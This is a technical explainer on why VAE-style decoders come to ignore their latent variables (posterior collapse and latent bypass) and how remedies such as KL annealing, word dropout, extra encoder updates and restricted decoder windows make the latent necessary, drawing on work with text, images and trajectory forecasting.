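# Why decoders ignore their latent variables, and how architecture can make a latent graph necessary

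## Encoders, decoders and what it means to ignore a latent variable

An encoder-decoder model consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses data into a small set of numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers back into data or into a prediction. The numbers are called the latent variable, written z, which the encoder has to infer because it isn't observed. Engineers use such models to generate text and images, forecast how people will move, and control robots. The decoder often receives other input besides z, and it can learn to predict well from that input alone, so that z has no effect on its output.

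Suppose a camera records two people, Ann and Ben, crossing a square, and a model has to forecast the next five seconds of their positions from the last three. The past positions are the context c, meaning everything the decoder sees apart from z. The future positions are the target y. The latent variable z is the yes-or-no answer to whether Ann and Ben are walking together. The recording does not contain that answer, but it would help the forecast, since people who walk together tend to stop together.

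During training, the encoder takes the past, c, and the future, y, and outputs a probability for "together", written q(z | c, y). The decoder takes c and a value of z and outputs a probability distribution over futures, p(y | c, z). When the model makes a real forecast, y is not yet known, so the model replaces the encoder with a distribution over z that doesn't depend on y, called the prior, p(z | c). Many models use a cruder prior, p(z), which is the same for every input.

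### The training objective

Training should make the recorded futures probable under the model, which means raising their log-likelihood, log p(y | c). Computing it requires averaging the decoder's output over every possible z. With one yes-or-no latent, that is a sum of two terms. With 32 real-valued latents and a neural network for a decoder, it is an integral that can't be computed exactly. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which trains on a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead.

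The bound needs one definition. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(a ‖ b), is the average of log a − log b over samples from a. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Let E stand for the average over values of z drawn from the encoder. The derivation in Kingma and Welling (2019), *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, starts from an exact equation, which with a context added reads:

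log p(y | c) = E[ log p(y, z | c) − log q(z | c, y) ] + KL( q(z | c, y) ‖ p(z | c, y) )

The last term compares the encoder with the exact posterior, the distribution over z that Bayes' rule would give. Nobody can compute that term either, but it cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves something no larger than the log-likelihood. This is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Since p(y, z | c) equals p(z | c) times p(y | c, z), it splits in two:

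ELBO = E[ log p(y | c, z) ] − KL( q(z | c, y) ‖ p(z | c) )

The reconstruction term, on the left, is high when the decoder gives the true future a high probability given z. The KL term penalizes the encoder for moving its distribution away from the prior. Suppose the prior puts Ann and Ben together with probability 0.5, and the encoder, given the future, raises this to 0.99. The penalty is then about 0.64 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Being that sure of z improves the objective only if it makes the true future at least roughly 1.9 times as probable. Many models also multiply the KL term by a weight, β, which raises or lowers the penalty.

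### Graphs and message passing

Twenty people in the square form 190 pairs, and "who is walking with whom" becomes a graph with one node for each person and an edge between each pair that interacts. A latent graph is a latent variable that specifies, for each pair of agents, whether, how or how strongly one influences the other. The same idea applies to particles that pull on each other through invisible springs.

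A decoder uses such a graph through message passing. Each agent i starts with a state hᵢ, a list of numbers that describes it, and zⱼᵢ is 1 if there is an edge from j to i and 0 if there is none. One round takes two equations:

mⱼᵢ = zⱼᵢ · f(hᵢ, hⱼ)

h′ᵢ = g(hᵢ, Σⱼ mⱼᵢ)

Here f and g are small neural networks shared across all pairs and agents. The first equation computes a message from j to i and multiplies it by the edge, so the message is zero when the edge is missing. The second adds up the messages that reach agent i and combines the sum with the agent's old state. The decoder then forecasts Ann's path from her new state.

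Setting the edge between Ann and Ben to zero should therefore keep Ben's movements out of Ann's forecast. This works only if Ann's starting state is an agent-centric embedding, computed from Ann's data alone. If an earlier layer has already mixed the two paths, Ann's state contains information about Ben's movements before any message arrives, and setting the edge to zero doesn't remove it.

### Posterior collapse and latent bypass

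The literature often conflates two failures. In posterior collapse, the encoder's distribution equals the prior for every input, q(z | c, y) = p(z | c). The encoder gives Ann and Ben a 0.5 probability of being together whether they walked arm in arm or never met. In latent bypass, the decoder's output does not depend on z, so p(y | c, z) = p(y | c). The forecast is the same whether z is "together" or "apart".

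The two are easy to confuse because they are equivalent for the exact posterior. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the likelihood is the same for every value of z. This follows from Bayes' rule, which makes the posterior proportional to p(z | c) · p(y | c, z). If the second factor does not change with z, it cancels and leaves the prior. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, the second factor must be constant in z.

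A trained encoder only approximates the exact posterior, so either can collapse without the other. Wang and colleagues point out that an overly restrictive family of encoders can collapse even where the exact posterior does not. The opposite case, an informative encoder and a decoder that ignores it, is harder to reach under the full ELBO. Once the decoder ignores z, the reconstruction term is the same for every encoder, so the KL term only lowers the ELBO and the best encoder is the prior. *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse* (Melis, György and Blunsom, 2020) uses this argument to explain collapse in models whose decoders do not need z.

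When a model is trained on reconstruction alone, without the KL term, nothing pulls the encoder towards a prior, and there may not even be a prior. The decoder can still learn to predict from c alone. Training changes the encoder only through the effect of z on the decoder's output, so when that effect vanishes, the encoder stays roughly as it was. Its z may still vary from input to input and even look sensible, and a test for collapse would find nothing wrong. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) notes that criteria based on the KL term do not apply to an autoencoder that has no prior.

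In *The Latent That Never Was*, Kang (2026) tested the encoder and decoder separately in a robot controller called Action Chunking Transformers (ACT). ACT's decoder takes camera images and joint positions and outputs the next 100 actions. During training, an encoder also compresses the actions a human demonstrated into 32 latent numbers, z. Kang tested the encoder by counting active units, the latent numbers whose mean has a variance above 0.01 across inputs. Kang tested the decoder by comparing its error when given the real z with its error when given zeros.

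On a task where the robot passes a cube from one gripper to the other, the model had no active units at any KL weight from 0.001 to 10, and z made almost no difference to the error. Collapse and bypass therefore occurred together. Kang then used a method called free bits, which exempts a set amount of KL per latent number from the penalty. Up to all 32 units became active, but the real z still barely reduced the error. This is bypass without collapse, which a count of active units would not detect, although the result comes from one training run per setting.

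The count has a weakness on the encoder side too. Clapham and colleagues compared it with their own entropy-based test across 180 trained models, and the two disagreed on fewer than 1% of latent dimensions. But when the researchers rescaled the dimensions that both tests classify as collapsed, they could still read information such as the class label from them, so a dimension with a very weak signal can still carry information.

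### What a latent variable is worth to the loss

How much does a decoder lose by ignoring z? For the best possible decoders there is an exact answer. Draw a context and a target from the data, then draw z from the encoder. This gives a joint distribution over all three, and capital P will stand for the true probabilities under it. Let r(y | c) be any decoder that sees only the context. Averaged over the data, its log-likelihood is

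E[ log r(y | c) ] = E[ log P(y | c) ] − E[ KL( P(y | c) ‖ r(y | c) ) ]

The KL divergence is never negative, so no decoder beats r = P(y | c). The same argument with z added shows that no decoder of c and z beats P(y | c, z). Subtract one best score from the other:

gain from z = E[ log P(y | c, z) ] − E[ log P(y | c) ] = I(y; z | c)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between y and z given c. It measures how much information z adds about the target when the context is already known, which is usually much less than z provides without the context.

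Suppose the only open question about the next five seconds is whether Ben turns left or right at a fountain. If the context leaves this at fifty-fifty, a latent that settles it reduces the average log loss by log 2, or 0.69 nats. If Ben has already begun to turn and the context gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, no latent can reduce the average loss by more than 0.056 nats. Differences between training runs can easily hide a gap that small. So when the context predicts well, we should expect a decoder that ignores z to score almost as well as one that uses it. The small gap is little evidence about whether Ann and Ben are together.

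The gain can also be exactly zero. Some forecasters compute z from the past alone, so that the encoder still works when the future is unknown. Then z is a function of c, perhaps with some random noise, and contains no information about the future that c lacks. Even a perfectly correct graph therefore cannot improve the predictions of an ideal decoder that sees the whole context. A ready-made graph may still make a real decoder's task easier, but the loss does not guarantee this.

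The identity is about log-likelihood, while forecasters often report errors in metres. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) requires that replacing an outcome with an equivalent summary never raises the measured benefit of extra information. For outcomes with three or more possible values, it shows that only conditional mutual information, up to a constant factor, meets this requirement. Average distance does not, so the gain in metres can differ from the gain in nats. If the gain in nats is zero, however, the gain under any loss is also zero, because y is then independent of z once c is known.

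Jiao and colleagues also relate the quantity to Granger causality, the economist Clive Granger's criterion that one series causes another if its past improves the forecast of the other. Applied to Ann and Ben, the test compares forecasts of Ann with and without Ben's past. If Ann's own past already shows the pace the two have settled into, Ben's past adds little to the forecast, however close they are.

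Even with the best decoder, using z does not raise the ELBO. A derivation in *Cola2* (2026), a paper on language models, splits the average KL term into I(y; z | c) plus a second part, which is zero only if the prior matches the encoder's average output for each context. With the best decoder, z improves the reconstruction term by I(y; z | c) but increases the KL term by at least as much. Melis and colleagues accordingly describe the ELBO as neutral about how much information the latent carries. If the KL term has a weight above 1, using z lowers the objective. ACT's default weight is 10, and the total reconstruction error in Kang's trained models was about 0.09, so even if z removed all of that error, the improvement would offset a KL of at most 0.009 nats.

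With the KL weight at zero, Kang found the reverse, with z cutting the reconstruction error by 84%. This does not rule out bypass without a KL term. ACT's encoder reads the same actions that the decoder has to output, so an unpenalized z can pass them to the decoder, and I(y; z | c) is large. We should expect bypass when z can add little to the context, either because the encoder saw only the past or because z is as small as a few edges.

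The decoders discussed so far can compute P(y | c), but an architecture can prevent this. Suppose the decoder must forecast Ann from Ann's past and z, and Ben from Ben's past and z, with no other link between them. If the two tend to stop together, separate forecasts that ignore z cannot reproduce this, and the likelihood stays lower than it could be until z contains the information that links them. Melis and colleagues proved more generally that a model that ignores its latent can match the data perfectly if and only if the data satisfy the independence assumptions built into the decoder. Designers can therefore make the latent necessary by choosing assumptions that the data violate. The guarantee still depends on a decoder with enough capacity and on training that finds the optimum.

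A decoder that ignores z is harmless if only the forecasts matter, and deleting the encoder would then save computing time. But people often want the latent too. A planner may use it to explain why the model expects Ben to stop, or change it to see what happens if the two part ways. A scientist may want the graph to learn which agents influence which. None of these uses works if the decoder's output would be the same for any z.

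A decoder can also use z even if z doesn't mean what its designers intended. ACT's latent was supposed to capture a demonstrator's style. In the model without a KL penalty, where the decoder did rely on z, Kang tried to predict the timing, speed, smoothness and path length of whole demonstrations from it. The best score was 0.002, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Predicting the average speed of just the short stretch of motion given to the encoder scored 0.61.

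## Sentences: a decoder that can see the previous words

The first detailed account of posterior collapse came from a model of English sentences. Language models of the time predicted each word from the words before it, and no part of them represented the topic or length of the whole sentence. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues tried to add this information with a latent variable z that summarizes the sentence before the decoder writes its first word.

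The encoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent neural network that can retain information over many steps. It reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word. From what the encoder has read, the model computes the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution and draws z from it. The decoder, a second LSTM, starts from z and outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each position in turn. The prior over z is the same standard Gaussian for every sentence.

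During training, the decoder receives the true previous word at each step, whatever it predicted itself. This is teacher forcing. The log-likelihood of a sentence x with T words is then a sum over its words:

log p(x | z) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

The decoder has to produce the whole sentence, but it sees the earlier words when it predicts each one. Suppose the sentence is "The horse refused to leave its stable" and z encodes the topic, horses. Then z helps the decoder predict "horse". When the decoder predicts "stable", it has already seen "horse", so z adds almost nothing.

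When Bowman and colleagues trained this model without special measures, almost every run ended with the encoder's distribution equal to the prior and a KL term of zero, so the decoder had become an ordinary language model. They attributed this to the decoder's strength and to the order in which it learns. An LSTM reacts strongly to small changes in its hidden state, so the random noise in z disturbs it early in training. It therefore first learns to ignore z and predict from the previous words. After that, almost no gradient reaches the encoder, and the model continues to ignore z.

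### What the latent saves and what it costs

Bowman and colleagues measured how useful z was on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English text, with and without giving the decoder the previous words. Without them, the decoder's only inputs were z and the number of words it had already produced. The table gives the test results in nats per sentence, where lower is better.

| Model | Cost of the words | KL term | Total |
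|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, sees previous words | 100 | none | 100 |
| VAE, sees previous words | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| Language model, no previous words | 135 | none | 135 |
| VAE, no previous words | 110 | 15 | 125 |

When the decoder could see the previous words, z reduced the reconstruction loss by 1 nat but added 2 nats of KL; when it could not, z reduced the loss by 25 nats and added 15 of KL. For the VAE in the second row, the researchers considered only settings in which the KL term was clearly above zero, which required two remedies. Without both remedies, the VAE matched the language model, so ignoring z gave the better score. The comparison is slightly unfair to the VAE, because its total is a bound on its likelihood while the language model's is exact, but a gap of 1 nat in 100 is small either way.

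The same kind of latent helps a decoder much more when the decoder can't see the previous words, because it then has to predict each word separately. If z encodes "horses", it makes "horse", "stable" and "saddle" all more probable, which lowers the reconstruction loss on each word, while the KL term counts the topic only once. A decoder that sees the previous words can infer the topic from the first of the three, so z helps it less with the other two.

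Suppose a decoder that sees the previous words needs 100 nats to encode a sentence. If the encoder supplies a z that saves 3 nats on the words but adds 5 nats of KL, the total rises to 102. Training therefore pushes the encoder back to the prior, and z becomes noise that can't help the decoder. If the decoder can't see the previous words, the same z might save 1 nat on each of eight words. It then saves 8 nats and still adds only 5 of KL, so training keeps it.

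At best, z would reduce the reconstruction loss by exactly as much as it adds to the KL term. Melis and colleagues described this neutrality, and the next section uses the bits-back argument to express it as a code length. The 2 nats missing in the toy example represent any shortfall from this ideal, such as a decoder that uses z poorly. Because z gives no net gain even in the best case, small flaws are enough to make using it worse than ignoring it.

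### Two remedies

Bowman and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, KL annealing, multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training. In the toy example, z adds 5 nats to the KL term and saves 3, so it is worth keeping while the weight is below 0.6. Once the weight reaches 1, z is worth keeping only if the decoder has learned to save more than 5 nats with it. On the Penn Treebank, the KL term rose sharply while the weight was small, fell sharply as the weight increased, and then slowly climbed again.

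Once annealing has raised the weight on the KL term to 1, the objective is the ordinary ELBO, so annealing can help only if collapse depends on the path training takes. According to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), the KL term normally still vanishes as the weight grows to 1 unless annealing is combined with word dropout or early stopping.

The other remedy, word dropout, restricts the context. During training it replaces a random share of the true previous words with a token that means "unknown word". The decoder may not see "horse", so a z that encodes the topic becomes useful again. Ordinary dropout, which sets random entries of the word representations to zero, did not have this effect in Bowman and colleagues' tests.

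"Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space" varied the share of previous words hidden from the decoder on the Books Corpus, about 80 million sentences, mostly from fiction. Hiding more words increased the information in z but worsened the overall likelihood. The decoder also wrote the most probable sentence for each of several random values of z. With no words hidden, it produced stock phrases such as "thank you," he said. With a quarter hidden, the sentences were varied and mostly grammatical. With half hidden, they began to repeat themselves, and with all hidden, they were no longer English. Even with all words hidden, the KL term never exceeded the reconstruction loss.

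The latent variable helped most clearly on a task where the decoder started with no previous words to rely on. Bowman and colleagues asked their models to fill in the last fifth of a sentence. The decoders wrote from right to left, so they had to produce the missing words first, and the plain language model fell back on generic endings. A classifier trained to tell completed sentences from real ones was right 89% of the time for the language model and 86% for the VAE. Both models' sentences were easy to distinguish from real ones, though the VAE's were slightly harder.

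Both remedies soon became routine. *Generating Sentences Using a Dynamic Canvas* (2018) trained a model of this kind for comparison, raising the KL weight over the first 20,000 iterations and hiding 30% of the words.

### Which words are worth hiding

Uniform word dropout hides "the" as often as "horse". Miladinović, Shridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Drop Out*, worked out what each hidden word removes. If the model hides the previous word xₜ₋₁ with probability d, the objective falls on average by d times

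log [ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z) / p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₂, z) ]

Hiding the previous word from the decoder removes the information that word gives about the next one beyond what the earlier words and z already provide. Training can make up for this loss by extracting more from the earlier words or by storing more in z. If the previous word added little new information, hiding it creates little pressure to do either. It is therefore most useful to hide the words that the decoder relies on most and that z could replace.

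To find them, Miladinović and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to lower the objective that the VAE raises. The adversary is an LSTM that reads the sentence, samples a score for each word from a learned distribution, and hides the words with the lowest scores. The researchers fixed the number of hidden words because the adversary would otherwise hide them all. They also added a penalty that keeps the scores partly random, so that the adversary doesn't repeatedly hide words the VAE could never learn to do without.

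The adversary mostly hid verbs, nouns and interjections and left punctuation and articles visible. In short descriptions of everyday scenes, it tended to hide the verb that named the activity. In questions from Yahoo, it hid words such as "what", "how" and "when". These words constrain much of what follows, so it makes sense that hiding them moves information into z.

The adversary improved only slightly on random hiding. On the Yahoo texts, uniform dropout worked best with 40% of the words hidden and gave a KL term of 14.4 nats and a negative ELBO of 329.5. The adversary reached the same KL term with 30% hidden and a negative ELBO of 328.4. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the two had the same ELBO, and the KL term was 5.9 with uniform dropout and 6.5 with the adversary, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on each. Miladinović and colleagues call the gains modest. Most of the benefit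 came from hiding words at all, since the same model without dropout had KL terms of 4.2 on Yahoo and 2.3 on Yelp.

*Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (Havrylov and Titov, 2020) trains the decoder without teacher forcing, so it writes a sentence from z and sees its own earlier words instead of the true ones. At each step, the decoder is trained to predict the next word that would keep the result closest to the true sentence, counted in insertions, deletions and substitutions. The decoder can then get information about the true sentence only through z. On a corpus of short sentences, the KL term was 0.01 nats for an ordinary VAE and 31.9 nats for a model trained this way.

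They also compared their model, which was trained on its own output, with a VAE that had a reduced KL weight, choosing a pair with almost the same KL term (19.35 and 19.29 nats). The VAE reproduced words less accurately towards the end of the sentence, and its accuracy fell faster than their model's. Havrylov and Titov attribute this to the VAE relying too much on the previous words and being unable to recover from its own mistakes. Models with equal KL terms can therefore use z to different degrees, as Kang's runs with free bits also showed.

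### An encoder that lags behind

He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, offered a rival explanation, in which the encoder is too slow. They started from the exact equation behind the ELBO, which for a sentence x reads:

ELBO = log p(x) − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x) )

An update to the decoder can raise the ELBO by making the sentence more probable or by moving the exact posterior towards the encoder's current output. If the encoder still outputs the prior, the decoder can make the last term zero by ignoring z.

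He and colleagues distinguish two partial forms of collapse. In model collapse, the exact posterior equals the prior, which means the decoder ignores z, by Wang and colleagues' theorem. In inference collapse, the encoder's distribution equals the prior. Both hold approximately at the start of training, when the networks are random and z is nearly independent of the sentence. Full collapse is a stable state in which both hold.

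They observed this on artificial sequences of ten symbols, which an LSTM had generated from a known latent. They trained a VAE with a single latent number and tracked 500 sequences, recording the mean of the exact posterior and the mean of the encoder's distribution for each. Both means started near zero. Then the exact posterior means spread out, so the decoder had begun to use z, while the encoder's means stayed at zero. Later the exact posterior means also returned to zero, and the model collapsed.

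To fix this, He and colleagues updated the encoder before each decoder update until the ELBO stopped improving, which usually took 30 to 100 encoder updates. They returned to ordinary training when the information in z, measured on held-out data, stopped growing, usually in fewer than five epochs (passes through the training data). The model and the final objective stay the same. The table gives their negative log-likelihoods and KL terms in nats per text, averaged over five runs. Yahoo texts average 78 words and Yelp reviews 96.

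| Model | Yahoo, neg. log-lik. | Yahoo, KL | Yelp, neg. log-lik. | Yelp, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without z | 328.0 | none | 358.1 | none |
| VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 358.3 | 0.0 |
| VAE with KL annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 357.9 | 0.0 |
| VAE with extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 356.9 | 3.4 |
| VAE with both | 326.7 | 5.7 | 355.9 | 3.8 |

The extra encoder updates prevented collapse in both corpora. On Yahoo, the VAE did better than the plain language model only when these updates were combined with annealing. Training took 2.2 times as long as for an ordinary VAE on Yahoo and 3.7 times as long on Yelp. Ten encoder updates per decoder update were too few, giving a KL term of 1.1 on Yelp, compared with 3.6 for thirty. He and colleagues also tried raising the encoder's learning rate instead. The model still collapsed at rates up to six times the decoder's, and the KL term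 exploded at eight times or more.

### Whether the two explanations compete

Bowman and colleagues thought that the decoder learns to ignore z at the outset, but in He and colleagues' plots it starts to use z, then stops because the encoder doesn't keep up. The plots are evidence against Bowman and colleagues' account, but the data were artificial, and He and colleagues had set up the generator to depend strongly on its latent. In real text, where z is less useful, the decoder may never start to use it.

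The results in the table show that a decoder that sees the previous words can still use its latent. With the same decoder and the same objective, extra encoder updates raised the KL term from zero to 5.6 nats. The collapsed model was also 2.3 nats worse than the best alternative on Yahoo, so its training had got stuck at an avoidable solution. Collapse isn't an avoidable training failure in every model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* that it is more than an optimization failure, and the section on linear models covers cases where it is the true optimum.

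The decoder's strength still affects how much information z contains. A KL term of 5.7 nats is less than 2% of the negative ELBO of an average Yahoo text. Miladinović and colleagues reached 14.4 nats by hiding words from the decoder, with the same negative ELBO of 328.4 that He and colleagues had obtained with both of their remedies. The models aren't strictly comparable, because the later decoder had twice as many hidden units and an extra connection from z. He and colleagues also tested only a weakened decoder, with ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.5 on its inputs and outputs. The dropout did not prevent collapse in their baseline, but it may have made the extra encoder updates more effective.

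Annealing also works better than the table suggests. In an appendix, He and colleagues raised the KL weight more slowly, over 100,000 iterations. The VAE then reached 327.5 on Yahoo with a KL term of 4.3, and 356.8 on Yelp with a KL term of 1.9. Extra encoder updates without annealing scored 328.0 and 357.0. Slow annealing therefore did as well as the extra updates, though the best schedule differed between datasets and has to be found by trial. It may work because, while the KL weight is low, the encoder can move away from the prior with little penalty and has time to catch up with the decoder.

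The two explanations are compatible. The previous words already contain most of what z could add, so using z gains a few nats at best, and that is too little to keep the decoder using z while the encoder is still catching up. The decoder would probably keep using a more valuable latent despite the same lag. This also explains why combining two remedies gave the best likelihoods in the table.

### Text models since 2025

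Collapse is still a problem in models newer than the LSTM. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) describes it as a well-known challenge for text, and avoids it with a decoder that sees no previous words. A sequence of latents, linked over time by a Gaussian process, carries the dependence between neighbouring words instead. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) combines the two older ideas. It fits a separate distribution over z to each training sequence in 16 fast steps, so there is no shared encoder that could lag, and its decoder sees only a short window of earlier text.

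Other models change the objective. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) adds a loss for predicting masked words, to keep the encoder from losing the meaning of a text while the decoder memorizes its surface. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) reports that Optimus, an earlier VAE built from Transformers, trained unstably because it raised and lowered its KL weight in cycles to avoid collapse. That paper's own model chooses each latent from a list of K learned vectors. With a uniform prior over the list, the KL term is always log K, so it doesn't pull the encoder towards the prior. But a decoder that predicts well from the previous words can still ignore the chosen vector.

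Pretrained language models make bypass even easier, because the decoder can already predict well without z before training on the latent begins. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) wanted z to encode which method a model uses to solve a problem, for example which sorting algorithm. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, on artificial tasks that allow several methods. Simple classifiers could identify the method from the model's internal states, but training with ELBO-style objectives preserved the model's answers and left z either unused or unrelated to the method.

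Their remedy resembles adversarial word dropout, applied to the words the decoder has to predict. They give more weight to words that the original model finds surprising, because it often commits to a method at those points. They also divide the reconstruction loss by the original model's average loss, so that a small absolute reduction can still compete with the KL term. With this objective, the same value of z tended to produce the same method on different problems. The effect weakened when they gave more weight to the unsurprising words instead. Unlike open-ended reasoning, all of the tasks had known methods and a format that a program could check.

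One recent model uses its latent heavily even though its decoder sees every previous word. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) splits a small pretrained language model at an intermediate layer. The lower layers compress a text of up to 1,024 tokens (about 760 words) into 256 vectors, and the upper layers reconstruct it from those vectors and the previous words. The version based on Qwen2.5 reproduced 97.4% of held-out news articles word for word.

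Pathak and colleagues' model avoids collapse because its KL term doesn't limit how much z contains about each text. An ordinary VAE penalizes every nat of that information. Pathak and colleagues instead fit one Gaussian per latent coordinate to a whole batch of texts and compare it with the prior. The encoder has to keep its outputs in roughly the right range across the batch, but it can store any amount of information about each text. The previous words still predict the next word well, but they can't identify one article among all those that might begin the same way. The decoder therefore benefits from using z, which can identify the article with almost no KL penalty. This z is close to a copy of the text, which is useful for storing and generating documents but far from the short summary of topic and style that Bowman and colleagues wanted.

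## Images: limiting how much of the picture the decoder sees

A decoder can generate an image one pixel at a time, much as it generates a sentence word by word. PixelCNN, an image network from 2016, works row by row and predicts each pixel from those above it and to its left. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so these predictions are good, and a VAE with such a decoder tends to ignore its latent, as the sentence models did. Many image VAEs use a factorized decoder, which predicts every pixel from z alone, and collapse is less common in them. Melis and colleagues explain this with their theorem on independence assumptions. The pixels of a real image depend on each other, and a factorized decoder can model this dependence only through z.

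Between these extremes, a decoder can see some of the earlier pixels. In *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) restricted the decoder to a small window around each pixel. Unlike word dropout, which hides random words during training, this limit is permanent, and its shape determines which information has to go into z.

### The bits-back argument

Bowman and colleagues had attributed collapse to how training proceeds. Chen and colleagues argued that with a strong enough decoder, most practical VAEs should ignore z even if training finds the best possible solution. They treat the VAE as a way of compressing images and measure code length in nats. An efficient code uses −log p nats for an outcome with probability p.

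Suppose a sender wants to transmit an image x to a receiver who has the same model. The sender draws z from the encoder, transmits it using the prior, and then transmits the pixels using the decoder's probabilities. The average cost is

E[ −log p(z) − log p(x | z) ]

This is wasteful because the encoder allows many values of z for the same image, and the sender picks one at random. The sender can make that choice carry a second message by using the bits of some other file in place of random numbers. The receiver decodes z, then x, runs the same encoder on x, and works out which bits led to that z. This returns −log q(z | x) nats on average, so the net cost is

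E[ log q(z | x) − log p(z) − log p(x | z) ] = −ELBO

The first two terms average to the KL term and the third is the reconstruction loss. Maximizing the ELBO therefore means finding the shortest code. By the exact equation behind the ELBO, the net cost also equals

−log p(x) + KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x) )

No code can be shorter on average than the entropy of the data, H, so the average net code length per image is at least H plus the average mismatch between the encoder and the exact posterior.

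Now suppose the decoder can reproduce the distribution of images without z. If it ignores z, the exact posterior is the prior, which the encoder can output exactly, so the code length is H. If it uses z, the code length is H only if the encoder matches the exact posterior for every image. Encoders usually output simple distributions such as Gaussians, which rarely match exactly, so the code that uses z is longer.

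For example, suppose encoding the pixels takes 80 nats without z and 74 with it. Sending z takes 10 nats, of which the sender recovers 4, so the total with z is still 80. If a slightly worse encoder lets the sender recover only 3, the total is 81, and training will favor dropping z.

Chen and colleagues use the term "information preference" for the decoder's tendency to model whatever it can from the pixels it sees, so that only the remainder goes into z.

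### Small windows

The decoder can be limited to predicting each pixel from z and a small window of pixels just above it and to its left. The window may show that a pen stroke continues downwards, but not whether the stroke belongs to a 3 or an 8. A decoder that ignores z can't keep distant parts of the image consistent, so its code is longer than H. Using z shortens the total code if it saves more than the encoder's mismatch adds. In the terms of Melis and colleagues' theorem, the window is an independence assumption that real images violate. Agent-centric embeddings, covered in the section on crowds and basketball, restrict the decoder's view of other people for a similar reason.

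Chen and colleagues first tested this on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. With the window, the KL term was 19.2 bits per image, versus 37.3 for the same model with a factorized decoder. The decoded images kept the digit's overall structure, but local details such as stroke width sometimes changed. The latent contained less information because the decoder supplied the fine detail.

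Without a latent, the small-window decoder needed 87.55 nats per image on a version of MNIST that redraws the black and white pixels at random from the grey originals. Adding a Gaussian latent lowered this to 79.48, with a KL term of 10.6. A more flexible, learned prior lowered it to 78.94 and raised the KL term to 11.7. In the sentence models, z did not help this much when the decoder saw every previous word.

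The size of the window determined what z contained. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the researchers compared windows from 4 by 2 pixels to 7 by 4, plus a few pixels to the left, for totals of 10 to 31 pixels. With the smallest window, z kept fairly detailed shapes. With the largest, it kept only rough shapes and often lost some of the colour, probably because colour is easy to predict from adjacent pixels. When the researchers showed the decoder only a grayscale version of the 7 by 4 window, z kept the colour and the decoded objects were easier to recognize.

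Limiting the decoder to a window does not guarantee that z captures what people care about. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, small patches matter more to a character's identity, and some decoded characters no longer had the same meaning as the original. Chen and colleagues conclude that designers have to decide which information they want z to capture, then choose a decoder that can't model that information alone.

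Limiting the window also lowers the likelihood. On CIFAR-10, the model needed 3.12 bits per dimension (per colour value of each pixel) with a 4 by 2 window and 2.95 with a 7 by 4 window. PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN without any latent, needed 2.92, which is about 90 bits per image fewer than the model with the 7 by 4 window. Someone who only wanted a good model of the images would therefore have no reason to add the latent.

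### Equal ELBO, different use of the latent

The bits-back argument says that z is a small net loss when the decoder is strong. If the encoder is perfect, the loss disappears, and the ELBO cannot distinguish a model that uses z from one that ignores it. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, described this with two quantities from the theory of compression. The distortion, D, is the reconstruction loss, and the rate, R, is the average KL term, so the ELBO is −(D + R). They proved that

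H − D ≤ I(x; z) ≤ R

where I(x; z) is the information that the encoder puts into z about the image. The left inequality holds because the best decoder that sees z still has a loss of H − I, and the right one because, as before, the KL term is that information plus any mismatch with the prior. Together they give D + R ≥ H. Every model with D + R = H has the best possible ELBO, whether R is zero or large.

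Alemi and colleagues showed this with a small artificial dataset. A hidden variable takes one of two values, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and noise is added to produce the observation. The observation contains 0.5 nats of information about the hidden variable. They trained one model on the ELBO and another to minimize D + |0.5 − R|, which pushes the rate towards 0.5. Both reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly. The ELBO model had a rate of 0.0002 nats and the other had a rate of 0.4999. Since D + R is about H for both, the second model's distortion must be about 0.5 nats lower.

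The second model also recovered the hidden variable, with two clusters in z that held about 70% and 30% of the probability. The ELBO-trained model had a single cluster that mixed the two values. Dozens of random initializations gave essentially the same results. However, the target of 0.5 came from the process that generated the data, and real data provide no such target.

On MNIST, they trained one architecture with an autoregressive decoder at different KL weights. The table gives nats per image.

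| KL weight | Distortion | Rate | Negative ELBO | What the reconstruction keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 80.6 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | Nothing about the input |
| 1.00 | 74.1 | 6.2 | 80.3 | The digit and its stroke width |
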